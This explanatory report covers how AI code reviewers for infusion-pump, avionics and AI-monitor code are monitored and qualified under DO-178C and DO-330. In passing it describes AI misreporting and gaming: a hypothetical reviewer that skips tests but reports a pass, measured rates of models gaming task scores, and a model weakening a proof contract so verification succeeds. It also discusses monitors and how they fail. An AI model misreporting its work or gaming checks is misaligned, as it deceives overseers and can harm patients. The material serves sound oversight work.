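# Monitoring frontier AI models that review safety-critical code

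## What a model reviewer does and what there is to monitor

Code review means checking a proposed change to software before it joins the shared code. For a long time, another programmer read the change, asked questions, and approved it or sent it back. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, now do much of this work. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI runs an automatic reviewer on every change its staff propose, and that by October 2025 the same reviewer was handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company.

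A model reviewer can work on any number of code changes at any hour. A team can ask a careless colleague what they looked at, but it can learn what the model did only by reading its comments or logs. Some of the code the model reviews can injure people when it fails, and some keeps AI systems under control. For such code, a company has to decide who or what monitors the reviewer and assess the risk of leaving it unmonitored.

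### From pull request to merge

Suppose a programmer at a company that makes infusion pumps, the bedside devices that deliver drugs into a patient's vein, wants the dose-entry screen to respond faster. She edits a copy of the code and opens a pull request, a proposed change submitted for review and approval. Her colleagues see a "diff", a list of the lines she added and removed. Automated tests and the model reviewer start running.

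Anthropic's *Code Review*, the manual for one such product, describes the steps of a review. Depending on the settings, a review starts when the pull request opens, each time the programmer uploads a new version, or when someone asks for it in a comment. Several AI agents (models that work through a task in steps, using software tools) read the diff and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. The system then checks every suspected defect against how the code behaves, to remove false alarms. It discards duplicates, ranks the rest by severity and posts each as a comment on the relevant line. A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25.

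Most earlier attempts at model review gave the model the diff and perhaps a little context. OpenAI's reviewer can open any file in the repository, which holds all the project's code, and can also run the code. Trębacz and colleagues found that a model with this access caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. In the pump example, the edited lines might be fine on their own, but a dose warning defined in another file might have appeared before the nurse could press "start" only because the screen was slower. The diff wouldn't show this, but a reviewer that can run the program could enter an excessive dose and check whether the warning appears.

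The effect of a review depends on the authority the company has given the model. On GitHub, where many companies keep their code, a review can be a comment, an approval or a request for changes. By default, GitHub's own reviewer, Copilot, leaves a comment, which does not count toward the approvals a project requires. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot's approval count, either for a whole company or only for chosen parts of the code (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). This option is off by default, and any new edit cancels the approval.

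Anthropic's reviewer neither approves nor blocks pull requests, and in Anthropic's training material a code owner, the person responsible for that part of the code, still has to sign off. Under guidance from the UK's Ministry of Justice, Copilot's comments are also advice, and the existing approval process stays in place. Once a pull request has its approvals, someone merges it into the shared code. By changing only a setting, the pump company could make the same review either advice to a colleague or the final decision before the merge.

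### Two kinds of safety-critical code

The pump example is close to a real case. In April 2026 the manufacturer ICU Medical began a recall of its Plum Solo pump, with 13,613 units in commerce. Such pumps have a hard dose limit, which a nurse cannot exceed, and a soft limit, which the nurse can override after a warning. Under certain conditions the soft-limit warning did not appear before delivery started, so a patient could receive too much or too little, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Plum Solo Precision IV Pump* (2026). The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, attributes the fault to a software design change. Internal testing found the fault, according to Health Canada's *Plum Solo and Plum Duo Precision IV Pumps*. The pump's software is safety-critical in the familiar sense that its failure can injure people.

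Code is also safety-critical when its failure can disable a safeguard that prevents serious harm. AI companies run monitors over the coding agents that work on their internal systems. OpenAI's monitoring examines an agent's reasoning and tool use for signs of deception or unauthorised action, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*. Ordinary code has to start such a monitor whenever an agent begins work. Suppose a cleanup change renames the setting that turns the monitor on, but one file still sets it under the old name. The program finds no value under the new name and defaults to "off". Nothing crashes and the agents keep working as before, but they are no longer monitored.

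Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examine this second kind of failure in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They apply hazard-analysis methods from fields such as aviation and nuclear power to a generic AI company whose agents write its code. One of the losses they focus on is the loss of human control over the company's infrastructure or code. They argue that the conditions for this loss can build up without any single dramatic failure, partly because code review examines changes one at a time, while permissions and exceptions accumulate across many changes.

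The two kinds of code also differ in how people discover failures. A tester or a nurse can notice a missing dose warning. If the monitor is off, the company has lost the tool it would have used to detect problems.

### Verdict and conduct

At the pump company, the model reviewer reports that it found no defects and that it ran the dose-limit tests and they passed. A monitor (a person, program or second model that watches what the reviewer does) has two things to check here.

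There are two things to monitor: the reviewer's verdict and its conduct. To check a verdict that a change is free of defects, someone has to examine the code again or see how the software behaves in use. To check whether the reviewer did the work it reports and stayed within its permissions, the evidence is the log of the files it opened and the commands it ran.

A reviewer can read every relevant file, run every test and still reach the wrong verdict because it overlooked the lost warning. It can also skip the tests, report a pass and still be right if the change happens to be sound. The second case is easier to miss, because if most changes are sound, a company that checks only verdicts could take a long time to notice the skipped tests.

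*AgentGuard* (2026) derives rules of behaviour from coding agents' faulty runs, and these rules give a fair idea of what bad conduct looks like. An agent that inspects a project should change nothing and should base its conclusions on evidence it has inspected. It should not change a test's target or pass criteria. If a command fails, it should keep the failure on record and not make up a result.

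Permissions also need monitoring because they can be broader than reviewing requires. Anthropic's reviewer needs to read the repository and write both comments and check results, but a company that installs it also grants broader permissions that other Claude features use. Monitors therefore need to use the log to establish whether the reviewer did anything besides review.

Models seem to behave very differently from one another. The security company Gray Swan measured how often they game a task for a better score without doing what it asks. Across 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати*, a report from the Bulgarian site Fakti.bg. It is unclear whether a model that cheats in test scenarios would also skimp on a code review, but the spread is wide enough that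 a company should not assume good conduct from a model it has not tested.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. According to its *Technical primer* (2026), effective monitoring detects mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. A model reviewer's mistakes are usually wrong verdicts, while unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies concern its conduct.

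Besides the log, there is often a chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes while it works on a task. A model that monitors another can read its actions, its chain of thought or both, as Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) note in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. Suppose the pump company's reviewer writes in its reasoning that the tests are slow and that it will just report a pass. The log would show that no test ran, which might have an innocent explanation, but the reasoning would rule that out.

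*Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors given the chain of thought did better in practical settings than monitors given only actions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a statement by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, recommends investing in chain-of-thought monitoring but warns that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. The method also helps less with verdicts, because a reviewer that never considered the dose warning may still produce reasoning that looks sound.

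People tend to look at the code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who work with coding agents, of whom 63% compared the agent's code with the requirements and 56% inspected the diff. Earlier research it cites found that developers sometimes relied on the final output and paid limited attention to the log of the agent's actions.

The agent's own summary is a poor substitute for that log. People who read an agent's explanation alongside its code tend to accept the stated intent, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), an account of the analysis by Carlucci and colleagues. A model reviewer's confident summary could plausibly have the same effect.

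### Recall, precision and the defect nobody sees

A reviewer can get a verdict wrong by missing a defect or reporting one that does not exist. Suppose a batch of pull requests at the pump company contains ten defects. The reviewer posts eight findings, of which six are real and two are false alarms.

- Recall is the share of real defects that the reviewer reports: 6 out of 10, or 60%.
- Precision is the share of reported defects that are real: 6 out of 8, or 75%.

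If the company tells the model to report only what it is sure of, the model might post four findings, all correct. Precision rises to 100% and recall drops to 40%. Both measures count every defect equally, which is a serious limitation for safety-critical code. A reviewer that catches nine defects out of ten has a recall of 90%, even if the one it misses is the lost dose warning.

False alarms leave plenty of evidence. The model comments on a particular line, and the programmer looks into it and finds nothing wrong. Anthropic attaches thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to each comment so she can report this, and GitHub (2026) now lets her record why she is closing a Copilot comment. After a few weeks of ordinary use, a company can estimate its reviewer's precision quite well.

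A missed defect produces no comment, so the developer has nothing to respond to. The review is clean, meaning it reports no defects, and looks the same as the clean review of a faultless change. The defect may never surface. If a later test, a user or a patient does run into it, someone still has to trace it back to the review that missed it.

Measuring recall requires known defects, either planted or already found by people. OpenAI used the second kind in one of its tests, and Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that the test set contains only issues humans had identified. If people had found five of the ten defects in the earlier example, and the reviewer's six correct findings included four of those five, its measured recall would be 80%, while its true recall would be 60%. Its other two correct findings would not count until a person confirmed them, and the three defects that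 both the people and the model missed would be left out of the calculation.

### Checks before the merge and after it

A blocking check is one that must pass before a change or an action goes ahead. Required approvals are blocking checks, and companies often make their automated tests blocking too. Anthropic's reviewer is not a blocking check by default. Its result always appears as "neutral", even when it finds a severe bug, and a review that crashes or times out does not block the merge.

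A team that wants to gate merges on the review can have its own software read the number of important findings and block the merge while that number is above zero. This stops people from ignoring those findings, but it doesn't catch problems the reviewer missed, because they add nothing to the count. The team also has to decide what the gate should do when a review fails and produces no count.

After-the-fact monitoring means examining the records of a model's work once the work is done. Nobody has to wait for the monitoring, but harm can occur before it happens. Carlucci and colleagues question whether a monitoring delay of 30 minutes is adequate given how fast agents act, and Help Net Security points out that the monitor's score may arrive after the pull request has merged.

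*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) raises the same worry in an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, for robot code written by AI agents. The delay between merging a faulty change and quarantining it is one of the points that could defeat the argument. The example company therefore has two people review each safety-relevant change, and the robot has physical limits that no code can override, so safety does not depend on catching every fault in time.

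How much a half-hour delay matters depends on the code. Pump software normally goes through a release process before it reaches a hospital, so an alarm 30 minutes after the merge would leave time to undo the change. But a change to the setting that starts an agent monitor may take effect at once, and undoing it does not reverse what the agents did in the meantime. Pump software is much harder to correct once it is at the bedside. ICU Medical had to write to its customers and ask clinicians to look for an icon on the screen while it developed a software update.

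### What "without oversight" means

Here, a model reviews code without oversight when its approval takes effect and no person, program or other model checks its verdict or its conduct. Ordinary tests may still run, but they cover only the cases someone thought to write down, and the model's judgement on everything else goes unchecked.

By this definition, an advisory reviewer has oversight as long as a person examines the change before approving it. If that person approves it because the model found nothing, the oversight is only nominal. Trębacz and colleagues see this as a serious risk with their own reviewer and warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

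A team at OpenAI has deliberately worked with almost no oversight. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how three engineers, later seven, built a product of about a million lines of code in five months, all of it written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agents opened roughly 1,500 pull requests, reviewed one another's work and often merged their own changes. People could review a pull request but did not have to. The team reasoned that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive," so it let few checks block a merge.

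People still set the priorities and validated outcomes, and background agents regularly scanned the code for deviations from the team's rules, but an individual pull request could be merged without any oversight. Lopopolo says that so few gates would be irresponsible in a team that produces code more slowly. The product was also an internal beta, so a bad change could be fixed the next day. Aircraft software rules are based on the opposite assumption, that errors can have serious consequences. They call for independence (verification by someone other than the developer) and tool qualification (evidence about a tool before anyone relies on its unchecked output).

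## Aircraft software rules and the unchecked tool

DO-178C is the main standard for software on civil aircraft. RTCA, a US standards body, published it in 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes an equivalent text as ED-12C. The standard predates AI code reviewers, but it addresses a closely related problem with detailed rules on when a company may rely on a software tool whose output nobody checks.

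The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, accepts DO-178C as one way to show that software meets the safety regulations. Companies can, in principle, choose another way. A company that chooses DO-178C has to follow it in all applicable respects, according to the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has matching guidance. EUROCAE was still teaching the standard as Europe's reference for airborne software in late 2026, according to its *ED-12C Aviation Software Standards*.

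### Levels and objectives

Before anyone applies DO-178C, engineers work out what would happen to the aircraft if a given piece of software failed. The worst outcome sets the software's level, from A to E. The level determines how many objectives the company must meet, and how many of those it must meet "with independence". An objective is a result that the company must support with evidence, for instance that the code complies with its detailed requirements.

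| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Needing independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 or 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 or 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 or 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 or 5 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

Published counts agree on the number of objectives but differ by three on how many require independence. The higher figures come from Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools for avionics software. The lower figures look right for level D. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study that reconstructs the reasoning behind the standard, lists only two quality assurance objectives at that level and no independent check of the code.

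On either count, moving from level C to level A adds only nine objectives but requires independence for 25 more of them. Who does the checking therefore accounts for much of the difference between the rules for software whose failure is serious and the rules for software whose failure can destroy an aircraft.

Code review follows the same pattern. At level D, the company tests the finished program against its high-level requirements, but no objective requires anyone to read the source code. Level C adds a check that the code complies with its low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to program from. Holloway and Graydon show that at level B the company must do that check with independence.

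Comparing code with its requirements is a narrower task than most model reviewers perform. A model that reviews pull requests looks for defects in a change and may never see the requirements. To meet the DO-178C objective, the company would have to give the model the requirements and keep a record of how it compared each one with the code.

### Whether a model can be independent of itself

DO-178C defines independence as a separation of responsibilities that ensures objective evaluation. For verification, someone other than an item's developer has to check it. The definition also allows the use of a tool that achieves the equivalent of the human check, so the standard doesn't rule out automated review even at level A.

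Under a related rule, whoever writes code from a low-level requirement should not also write the test cases for it. Suppose the requirement is that a warning sounds below 400 feet, and the programmer reads this as "at or below 400 feet". If she also writes the test, she will probably make the same mistake in it, and the test will pass.

If one session of a model writes the code and a second session reviews it, there is a reasonable case for calling the review independent. The second session has no memory of the first, works from different instructions and can start from the requirement without seeing the first session's reasoning. Two engineers on one team also share training and habits, yet they count as independent under the standard.

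But the two sessions run on the same trained network. If the wording of a requirement misled the model once, it may well do so again, and independence is meant to catch errors that the author and reviewer would otherwise share. Fresh context removes the author's bias toward its own work, but it doesn't provide an independent interpretation of the requirement.

The definition concerns people, so a company could try to get around this by naming an engineer who did not write the code as the verifier and treating the model as her tool. That might satisfy the definition on paper, whichever model wrote the code. But if she only forwards a clean review, the model has done all the verifying, and the company has to show that the model's check is equivalent to a human one. Having the same model write and review the code seems to defeat the purpose of the rule, even where a company can satisfy its wording.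 Using a reviewing model from another developer would be easier to defend, but the company would still need evidence that the tool works.

### When a tool needs qualification

The rules for that evidence are in DO-330, a companion standard on tool qualification. The committee that wrote it wanted to encourage automation where a tool is at least as dependable as the manual process it replaces, according to AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215 tool qualification document*.

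*DO-330 Introduction*, a guide by the consultancy AFuzion, explains that a company must qualify any tool that eliminates, reduces or automates a process DO-178C requires, unless someone verifies the tool's output. A spell-checker for code comments doesn't need qualification because it replaces nothing the standard requires. A program that checks whether the tests exercised every line of code does need qualification if nobody repeats the check.

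The company then matches the tool to one of three criteria:

- **Criterion 1:** the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
- **Criterion 2:** the tool automates a verification step and could miss an error, and the company also uses its result to justify dropping or reducing some other verification or development step.
- **Criterion 3:** the tool could miss an error within its intended use, but the company drops nothing beyond the step that the tool automates.

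The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), which ranges from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5, the least. The FAA sets out the combinations as follows.

| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

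At TQL-5, the company documents what it needs the tool to do in the tool operational requirements, then shows by testing that the tool does it in the company's own working environment. It can do this without help from the supplier. TQL-4 also requires evidence about how the tool was developed, including the developer's own requirements for the tool and tests against them.

The previous edition, DO-178B, put all verification tools in one category. The FAA now expects a company to requalify such a tool if its use calls for TQL-4, but a tool that needs only TQL-5 can stay under the old process.

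### Three uses of a model reviewer

For example, a model might review a change to the routine that limits how far an aircraft's elevator can move. The elevator is the tail surface that raises and lowers the nose, and the routine is level A software.

In the mildest use, an engineer checks all of the model's comments. If she also reviews the whole change herself, the model hasn't replaced any of her review, and the company doesn't need to qualify it. If she skips the lines that the model passed, it has replaced part of her review. Passing a line is also an output, and nobody has verified it, so the company needs to qualify the model.

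Checking a review that found no problems means examining the code again. The exemption for verified output is therefore less useful for an AI reviewer than for a tool whose results an engineer can check directly, such as a unit converter.

In the second use, a clean review from the model replaces the human review. The model could miss an error but can't insert one, and the company keeps all its other checks. This use falls under criterion 3, which requires TQL-5 even for level A software. The formal requirement is surprisingly light, apparently because testing and other verification can still catch a defect the model misses.

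In the third use, the company also drops robustness tests, which feed the elevator routine inputs outside the expected range. It argues that it no longer needs them because the model looks for mishandled inputs. One clean review now replaces two checks, so criterion 2 applies. TQL-5 is still enough at levels C and D, but at levels A and B the company needs TQL-4, which requires documents that only the model's developer could supply.

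The model's permissions can also change the required qualification level. If the model may write fixes as well as review code, and a fix goes into the elevator routine without verification, it falls under criterion 1, which means TQL-1 at level A.

One weakness of this scheme is that it classifies each use of a tool separately. A company could have one model review the requirements, the code and the test cases, and treat each as a criterion 3 use at TQL-5. A single misreading by the model could then pass all three checks. The light treatment of criterion 3 makes sense only if the remaining checks can fail independently of the tool.

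### Obstacles to qualifying a frontier model

To qualify the reviewer at TQL-5, the company writes down what the reviewer should do and tests whether it does it. Both steps are difficult when the reviewer is a frontier model.

A model can report a defect in one run and miss it in the next, even when the code is identical. A model that catches a certain defect in 80% of runs would still catch it three times in a row about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), so passing a few tests is weak evidence that it catches the defect reliably. DO-178B allowed companies to qualify only deterministic tools, which give the same output for the same input in the same environment. The FAA still lets companies with established DO-178B processes use them under certain conditions.

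A company can reduce the variation by fixing the model's settings, or run the review several times and act on every finding. If each run missed the defect 20% of the time, independently of the others, three runs would all miss it only 0.8% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because the same model is reading the same code each time.

Under the FAA's guidance, a change to a previously qualified verification tool or its operating environment calls for an impact analysis, followed by renewed verification or qualification. A company that uses a model over the internet may be unable to do this analysis, because the supplier may change the model, its instructions or the software around it without telling the company.

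A company could use a dated version of a model, which some suppliers offer and leave unchanged, but aircraft stay in service for decades and suppliers retire models much sooner. DO-178C also requires companies to control and archive what they need to reproduce and retest old software. A company could archive a model with downloadable weights, along with the program that runs it, but not a model that exists only on the supplier's servers. Most of the strongest models exist only on suppliers' servers, so a company may have to choose between the best reviewer and one it can archive.

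The hardest obstacle is probably the first document in the process, the tool operational requirements, which must state what the tool detects. For a conventional analyser, a company can write "reports every division whose divisor could be zero" and test that claim. But people value a model reviewer because it finds problems that nobody listed, such as the lost dose warning in the pump example. "Finds defects" is too vague to test, and no complete list of possible defects exists.

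The company could narrow the claim it makes for the model. For example, it could qualify the model only for checking that each low-level requirement has matching code, and leave the rest of the review to an engineer. Narrowing the claim would make qualification more manageable, but would give up some of the general judgement that made the model attractive. If the claim is precise enough, a conventional analyser may be the better tool.

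Another answer is to measure how often the model detects defects and accept it if the rate is high enough. The best argument for this is that the same objections apply to human reviewers, who vary from day to day and change over time, and nobody has a full list of what they detect. If the aim is a tool at least as dependable as the manual process, a company could plant defects in a sample of code, give it to both engineers and the model, and compare the results. Outside tests of model reviewers already produce such error rates.

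If a reviewer finds all *n* planted defects, the company can say with 95% confidence that the reviewer's true miss rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Showing a miss rate below 1% would take about 300 planted defects without a single miss, and showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000. The result would hold only for defects like the planted ones.

A regulator would also have to accept a detection rate as evidence. Qualification under DO-330 assesses whether a tool meets its stated requirements, and "detects at least 99% of this class of defect" is an unusual requirement for a verification tool. The FAA is open to other means of compliance, so a company could propose it. The company would do best to start with a fixed model, a narrow class of defects and level C software, where the baseline is a human review without independence.

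### Checks that don't depend on trusting the model

A company can avoid part of the problem by leaving the model's work on the code unrestricted and running a more predictable check afterward. The main candidates for that check are static analysis and formal proof.

Static analysis examines code without running it, by tracing the order in which instructions can execute and the values that can reach each one. In *Tool integration provides AI with the guardrails needed for embedded code generation*, Camacho and Krilenko (2026), two managers at the tool supplier Parasoft, write that such analysis can find memory leaks, data corruption and buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of the space reserved for its data. They recommend running it, together with tests built from requirements, on every update to AI-written code. Parasoft sells tools for this, so it has a commercial interest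 in this advice, but Camacho and Krilenko also expect developers to review and approve the results.

Static analysers differ in what a clean result means. Some look for patterns that often indicate a defect, and can miss defects. Others examine every possible execution for a defined class of error and raise an alarm whenever they cannot rule it out. If it works correctly, the second kind has 100% recall within that class, but it raises more false alarms.

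Formal proof extends this approach to whether the program does what it is meant to do. SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language, lets a programmer attach a contract to each routine. The contract states what must be true before the routine runs and what the routine guarantees afterwards. SPARK's tools turn the code and the contract into mathematical statements, and automatic provers try to prove each one for all permitted inputs. The tools report any statement that the provers cannot prove.

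For the elevator routine, the contract might guarantee that the output stays between −25 and +25 degrees. A test can try a few thousand commands, but a proof covers every command the routine can receive. The proof is as valid for code written by a careless model as for code written by a careful engineer, because it doesn't rely on the author's reasoning or summary.

However, a routine that always returned zero would satisfy the contract and leave the pilot with no control over the elevator. The contract must also guarantee that a command already within the limits passes through unchanged. If a model writes both the code and the contract, it could make the proof succeed by leaving out this second guarantee, with or without intent to deceive. Someone who understands the aircraft therefore has to review the contract.

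A proof also cannot correct a wrong requirement. If the safe limit at high speed is 15 degrees and the requirement gives 25, the prover will confirm that the code follows the 25-degree limit. DO-178C also depends on correct requirements. Holloway and Graydon point out that software can satisfy its high-level requirements perfectly and still fail to do its intended job. The standard relies on a separate safety process to get the system's requirements right.

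AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, is marketing GNAT Foundry, a product that combines AI-written code with SPARK proofs. In *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* (November 2026), AdaCore claimed that the product "proves every line". This is a supplier's claim about its own product, and even if it is true, each proof shows only that the code meets its contract, which may itself be wrong or incomplete.

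Provers and analysers can also be wrong, so a company that relies on their output without checking it needs to qualify them under the same criteria as a model. They are much easier to qualify, because the company can keep a fixed version, repeat a result and state exactly which property the tool checks. A company that wants credit for a proof can use DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C on formal methods that the FAA recognises.

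The same technique could protect an AI company's safeguards. In the earlier example, a renamed setting left the monitor off while agents kept working. An engineer could write a rule that no agent may start unless its monitor is running, and a prover could check every path to the start command. This check would have exposed the renamed setting, but only if someone had thought to write the rule.

### Cars, industrial equipment and medical devices

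Other sectors also require more evidence for a tool when its errors could do more harm, but they classify tools differently. ISO 26262, for road vehicles, classifies a tool by whether it could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and by how likely the company is to catch the tool's mistake. If the company is very likely to catch it, the tool needs no qualification. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, separates tools that can put errors into the running program from tools that can only fail to reveal them, so a model that reviews without editing would fall in the second group. Both standards also require more independent assessment as the risk rises. IEC 62304, for medical device software, has three safety classes, with C the most severe, but no equivalent of the TQL scale, so it gives a device maker less guidance on qualifying a model reviewer than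 DO-330 gives an aircraft maker.

ELISA's *Applying AI to safety critical product development* (2026), slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, shows how a company might apply the automotive approach to an AI tool that assists with software requirements. The presenters accept that the tool could introduce or mask errors, but they expect it to receive the lowest classification because it can't change the requirements by itself and later steps should catch its mistakes. They add that nobody may use it as the sole evidence that the requirements are adequate. Letting a model's clean review replace the human one would remove much of that protection.

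Standards for AI tools are being developed. A draft of ISO 22440, on AI and functional safety, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying these tools, according to ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026).

### EASA's AI rules in late 2026

EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. They set general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The comment period closed in March 2026, but EASA had not published its responses as of September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the specifications to individual parts of aviation. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned this proposal for 2026, but it had not appeared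 as of September.

In June, EASA (2026) also released a draft update to its technical guidance that adds more AI techniques and considers "advanced automation", in which the human user may not be present during the operation. Comments were due by 12 August.

Most of this work concerns AI used in aviation operations, for example to help a pilot or an air traffic controller. AI that helps engineers write or review software is handled separately. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, lists "trustworthy AI tools" separately from the rulemaking task. An aircraft maker that wants to use a model reviewer today therefore has to work mainly from DO-178C and DO-330.

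In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) proposed that tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. Under the proposal, a company that relies on the output in a safety-related activity without that verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This extends the logic of DO-178C to AI tools in general. The paper indicates EASA's direction, but it isn't a regulation and doesn't explain how a company could qualify a model whose output varies.

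NASA's software engineering handbook has a more cautious recommendation for the agency's own projects. Until agency policy changes, they should use AI only in applications that aren't safety-critical, unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented safety case and risk controls.

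## OpenAI's code reviewer and the choice to miss some defects

For OpenAI's own code reviewer, a more immediate problem than tool qualification was that developers ignore a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues, who described the reviewer in December 2025, accepted somewhat lower recall so that developers would trust its comments. This is sensible for most software, but OpenAI's own formula for deciding which findings to raise leads to a very different choice for code that can injure people.

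### What the reviewer adds to reading the diff

In the earlier example, a cleanup change renamed the setting that starts an agent monitor but left the old name in one file. A model that reads only the diff finishes fastest, but it sees only a rename that looks complete. With access to the whole repository, it can search for the old name and find that file. If it can also run the code, it can start an agent and check whether the monitor starts too. This test either confirms the suspected defect or saves a developer from a false alarm.

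Training affects which possible defects a code reviewer model reports. *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) presented GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI had trained specifically to review code and find critical flaws. Experienced engineers graded its comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. The general model GPT-5, given the diff and a default prompt, found many high-impact problems but also raised many false alarms. GPT-5-Codex's comments were less likely to be wrong or unimportant.

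Grading the comments was difficult. In a talk about the project, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers struggle to judge a comment on code they don't maintain. She had sometimes thought a comment on her own old code was wrong, then found after an hour of digging that the reviewer was right. A grader with less time could easily mark a subtle, correct finding as a false alarm. If OpenAI trained the reviewer on judgements like that, the reviewer would have learned to leave out some of its best findings.

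The reviewer also has to guess what the developer intended, and it often lacks the full environment the code will run in. In the monitor example, it might find the old name but be unable to start a real agent.

### When a finding is worth raising

Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to post a finding only when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

value of a finding = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

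P(correct) is the probability that the defect is real, and P(incorrect) is the probability that it isn't. The cost saved is the damage the defect would have done if nobody had caught it. Someone has to check the finding whether or not it is right, so the checking cost always counts in full. A false alarm does further damage, for instance when a developer rewrites code that was fine.

Under this rule, even a correct review comment can have negative value. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of pointing out a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook, which may not be worth anyone's attention.

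Most defects in ordinary software are easy to fix later, so the two costs matter a lot and the rule favours precision. Trębacz and colleagues also argue that people bypass a safeguard that is slow or noisy, which leaves it unable to catch any defects. They therefore improved the quality of the comments first and tried to raise recall only where doing so didn't make the comments worse.

Suppose a finding is 30% likely to be right, takes 0.25 hours to check and costs another 0.25 hours if it is a false alarm. Its value depends on what the defect would cost:

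- If a real defect costs 1 hour, the value is 0.3 × 1 − 0.25 − 0.7 × 0.25 = −0.125 hours, so the reviewer should stay silent.
- If a real defect costs 1,000 hours, the value is 0.3 × 1,000 − 0.25 − 0.7 × 0.25, or about +299.6 hours, so the reviewer should certainly speak up.

Spending 1,000 hours is not excessive for safety-critical code. If each of the 13,613 infusion pumps in the ICU Medical recall took five minutes of someone's time, the total would be more than 1,100 hours, not counting any harm to patients.

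The rule also gives a break-even probability, below which a finding isn't worth posting. If checking and false alarms take the same time as before, it is 40% for the one-hour defect and 0.05%, or one in 2,000, for the 1,000-hour defect. A threshold tuned for ordinary developers is therefore far too high for safety-critical code, where it would discard a 30% suspicion that a dose warning no longer appears.

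Longer checks barely affect this. If checking took an hour, as it did for Trębacz, the finding about the 1,000-hour defect would still be worth about 298.8 hours.

A pump company's threshold for posting a suspicion should probably be far below 40% but well above the formula's one in 2,000 (0.05%). The formula gives every false alarm the same weight, but an engineer who has already closed fifty of them may close the next finding unread, even if it is real. The right threshold also depends on how much attention the company is willing to devote to uncertain findings. It could assign one engineer to investigate them, or have a second model test them before anyone sees them.

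OpenAI makes the opposite choice when it trains models to write code. Automated checks grade the models' work, and Trębacz and colleagues want those checks to catch as many potential mistakes as possible, even if they are oversensitive. Presumably false alarms are more tolerable there because no developer has to read them.

### Changing the setting with custom instructions

A company can change the default. Trębacz and colleagues steered their models with instructions ranging from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible. They also expect some parts of a codebase to need more scrutiny than others.

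Teams put instructions for OpenAI's code reviewer in AGENTS.md, a text file in the repository that coding agents read. According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, the reviewer follows the AGENTS.md nearest to each changed file, so a folder can have its own rules. By default, the reviewer posts only findings labeled P0 or P1, the most serious problems. A team can change what counts as serious, and OpenAI gives the example of telling the reviewer to treat typos in documentation as P1.

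For its dose-limit code, the pump company might write: "Report as P1 any change that could let delivery start before a warning appears, even if you are unsure." The P1 label gets the finding past the priority filter. Without "even if you are unsure", the reviewer might still drop a serious problem that it rated only 30% likely.

*Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) tests how well such rules work. One example closely resembles the renamed monitor setting. A one-line cleanup renames an internal notification from "completed" to "done". The code still compiles, but any program listening for the old name stops receiving the notification. OpenAI's Codex team has a rule that tells reviewers to preserve these names.

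The test set contained known rule violations and similar changes that were safe. The reviewer reported 98% of the required findings with the rules and 58.3% without them. This large gain in recall applies only to problems that someone had foreseen and written down.

Srikanth also found that broad instructions easily create noise, while small sets of rules that apply to specific code work better. He recommends that a rule state what must stay true and what a safe change would look like. But narrow rules cover only anticipated defects, which is a drawback for safety-critical code. An instruction to report anything suspicious would cover unexpected defects too, but with more noise. A pump company probably needs both, with the broad instruction limited to the few folders where a missed defect could hurt someone.

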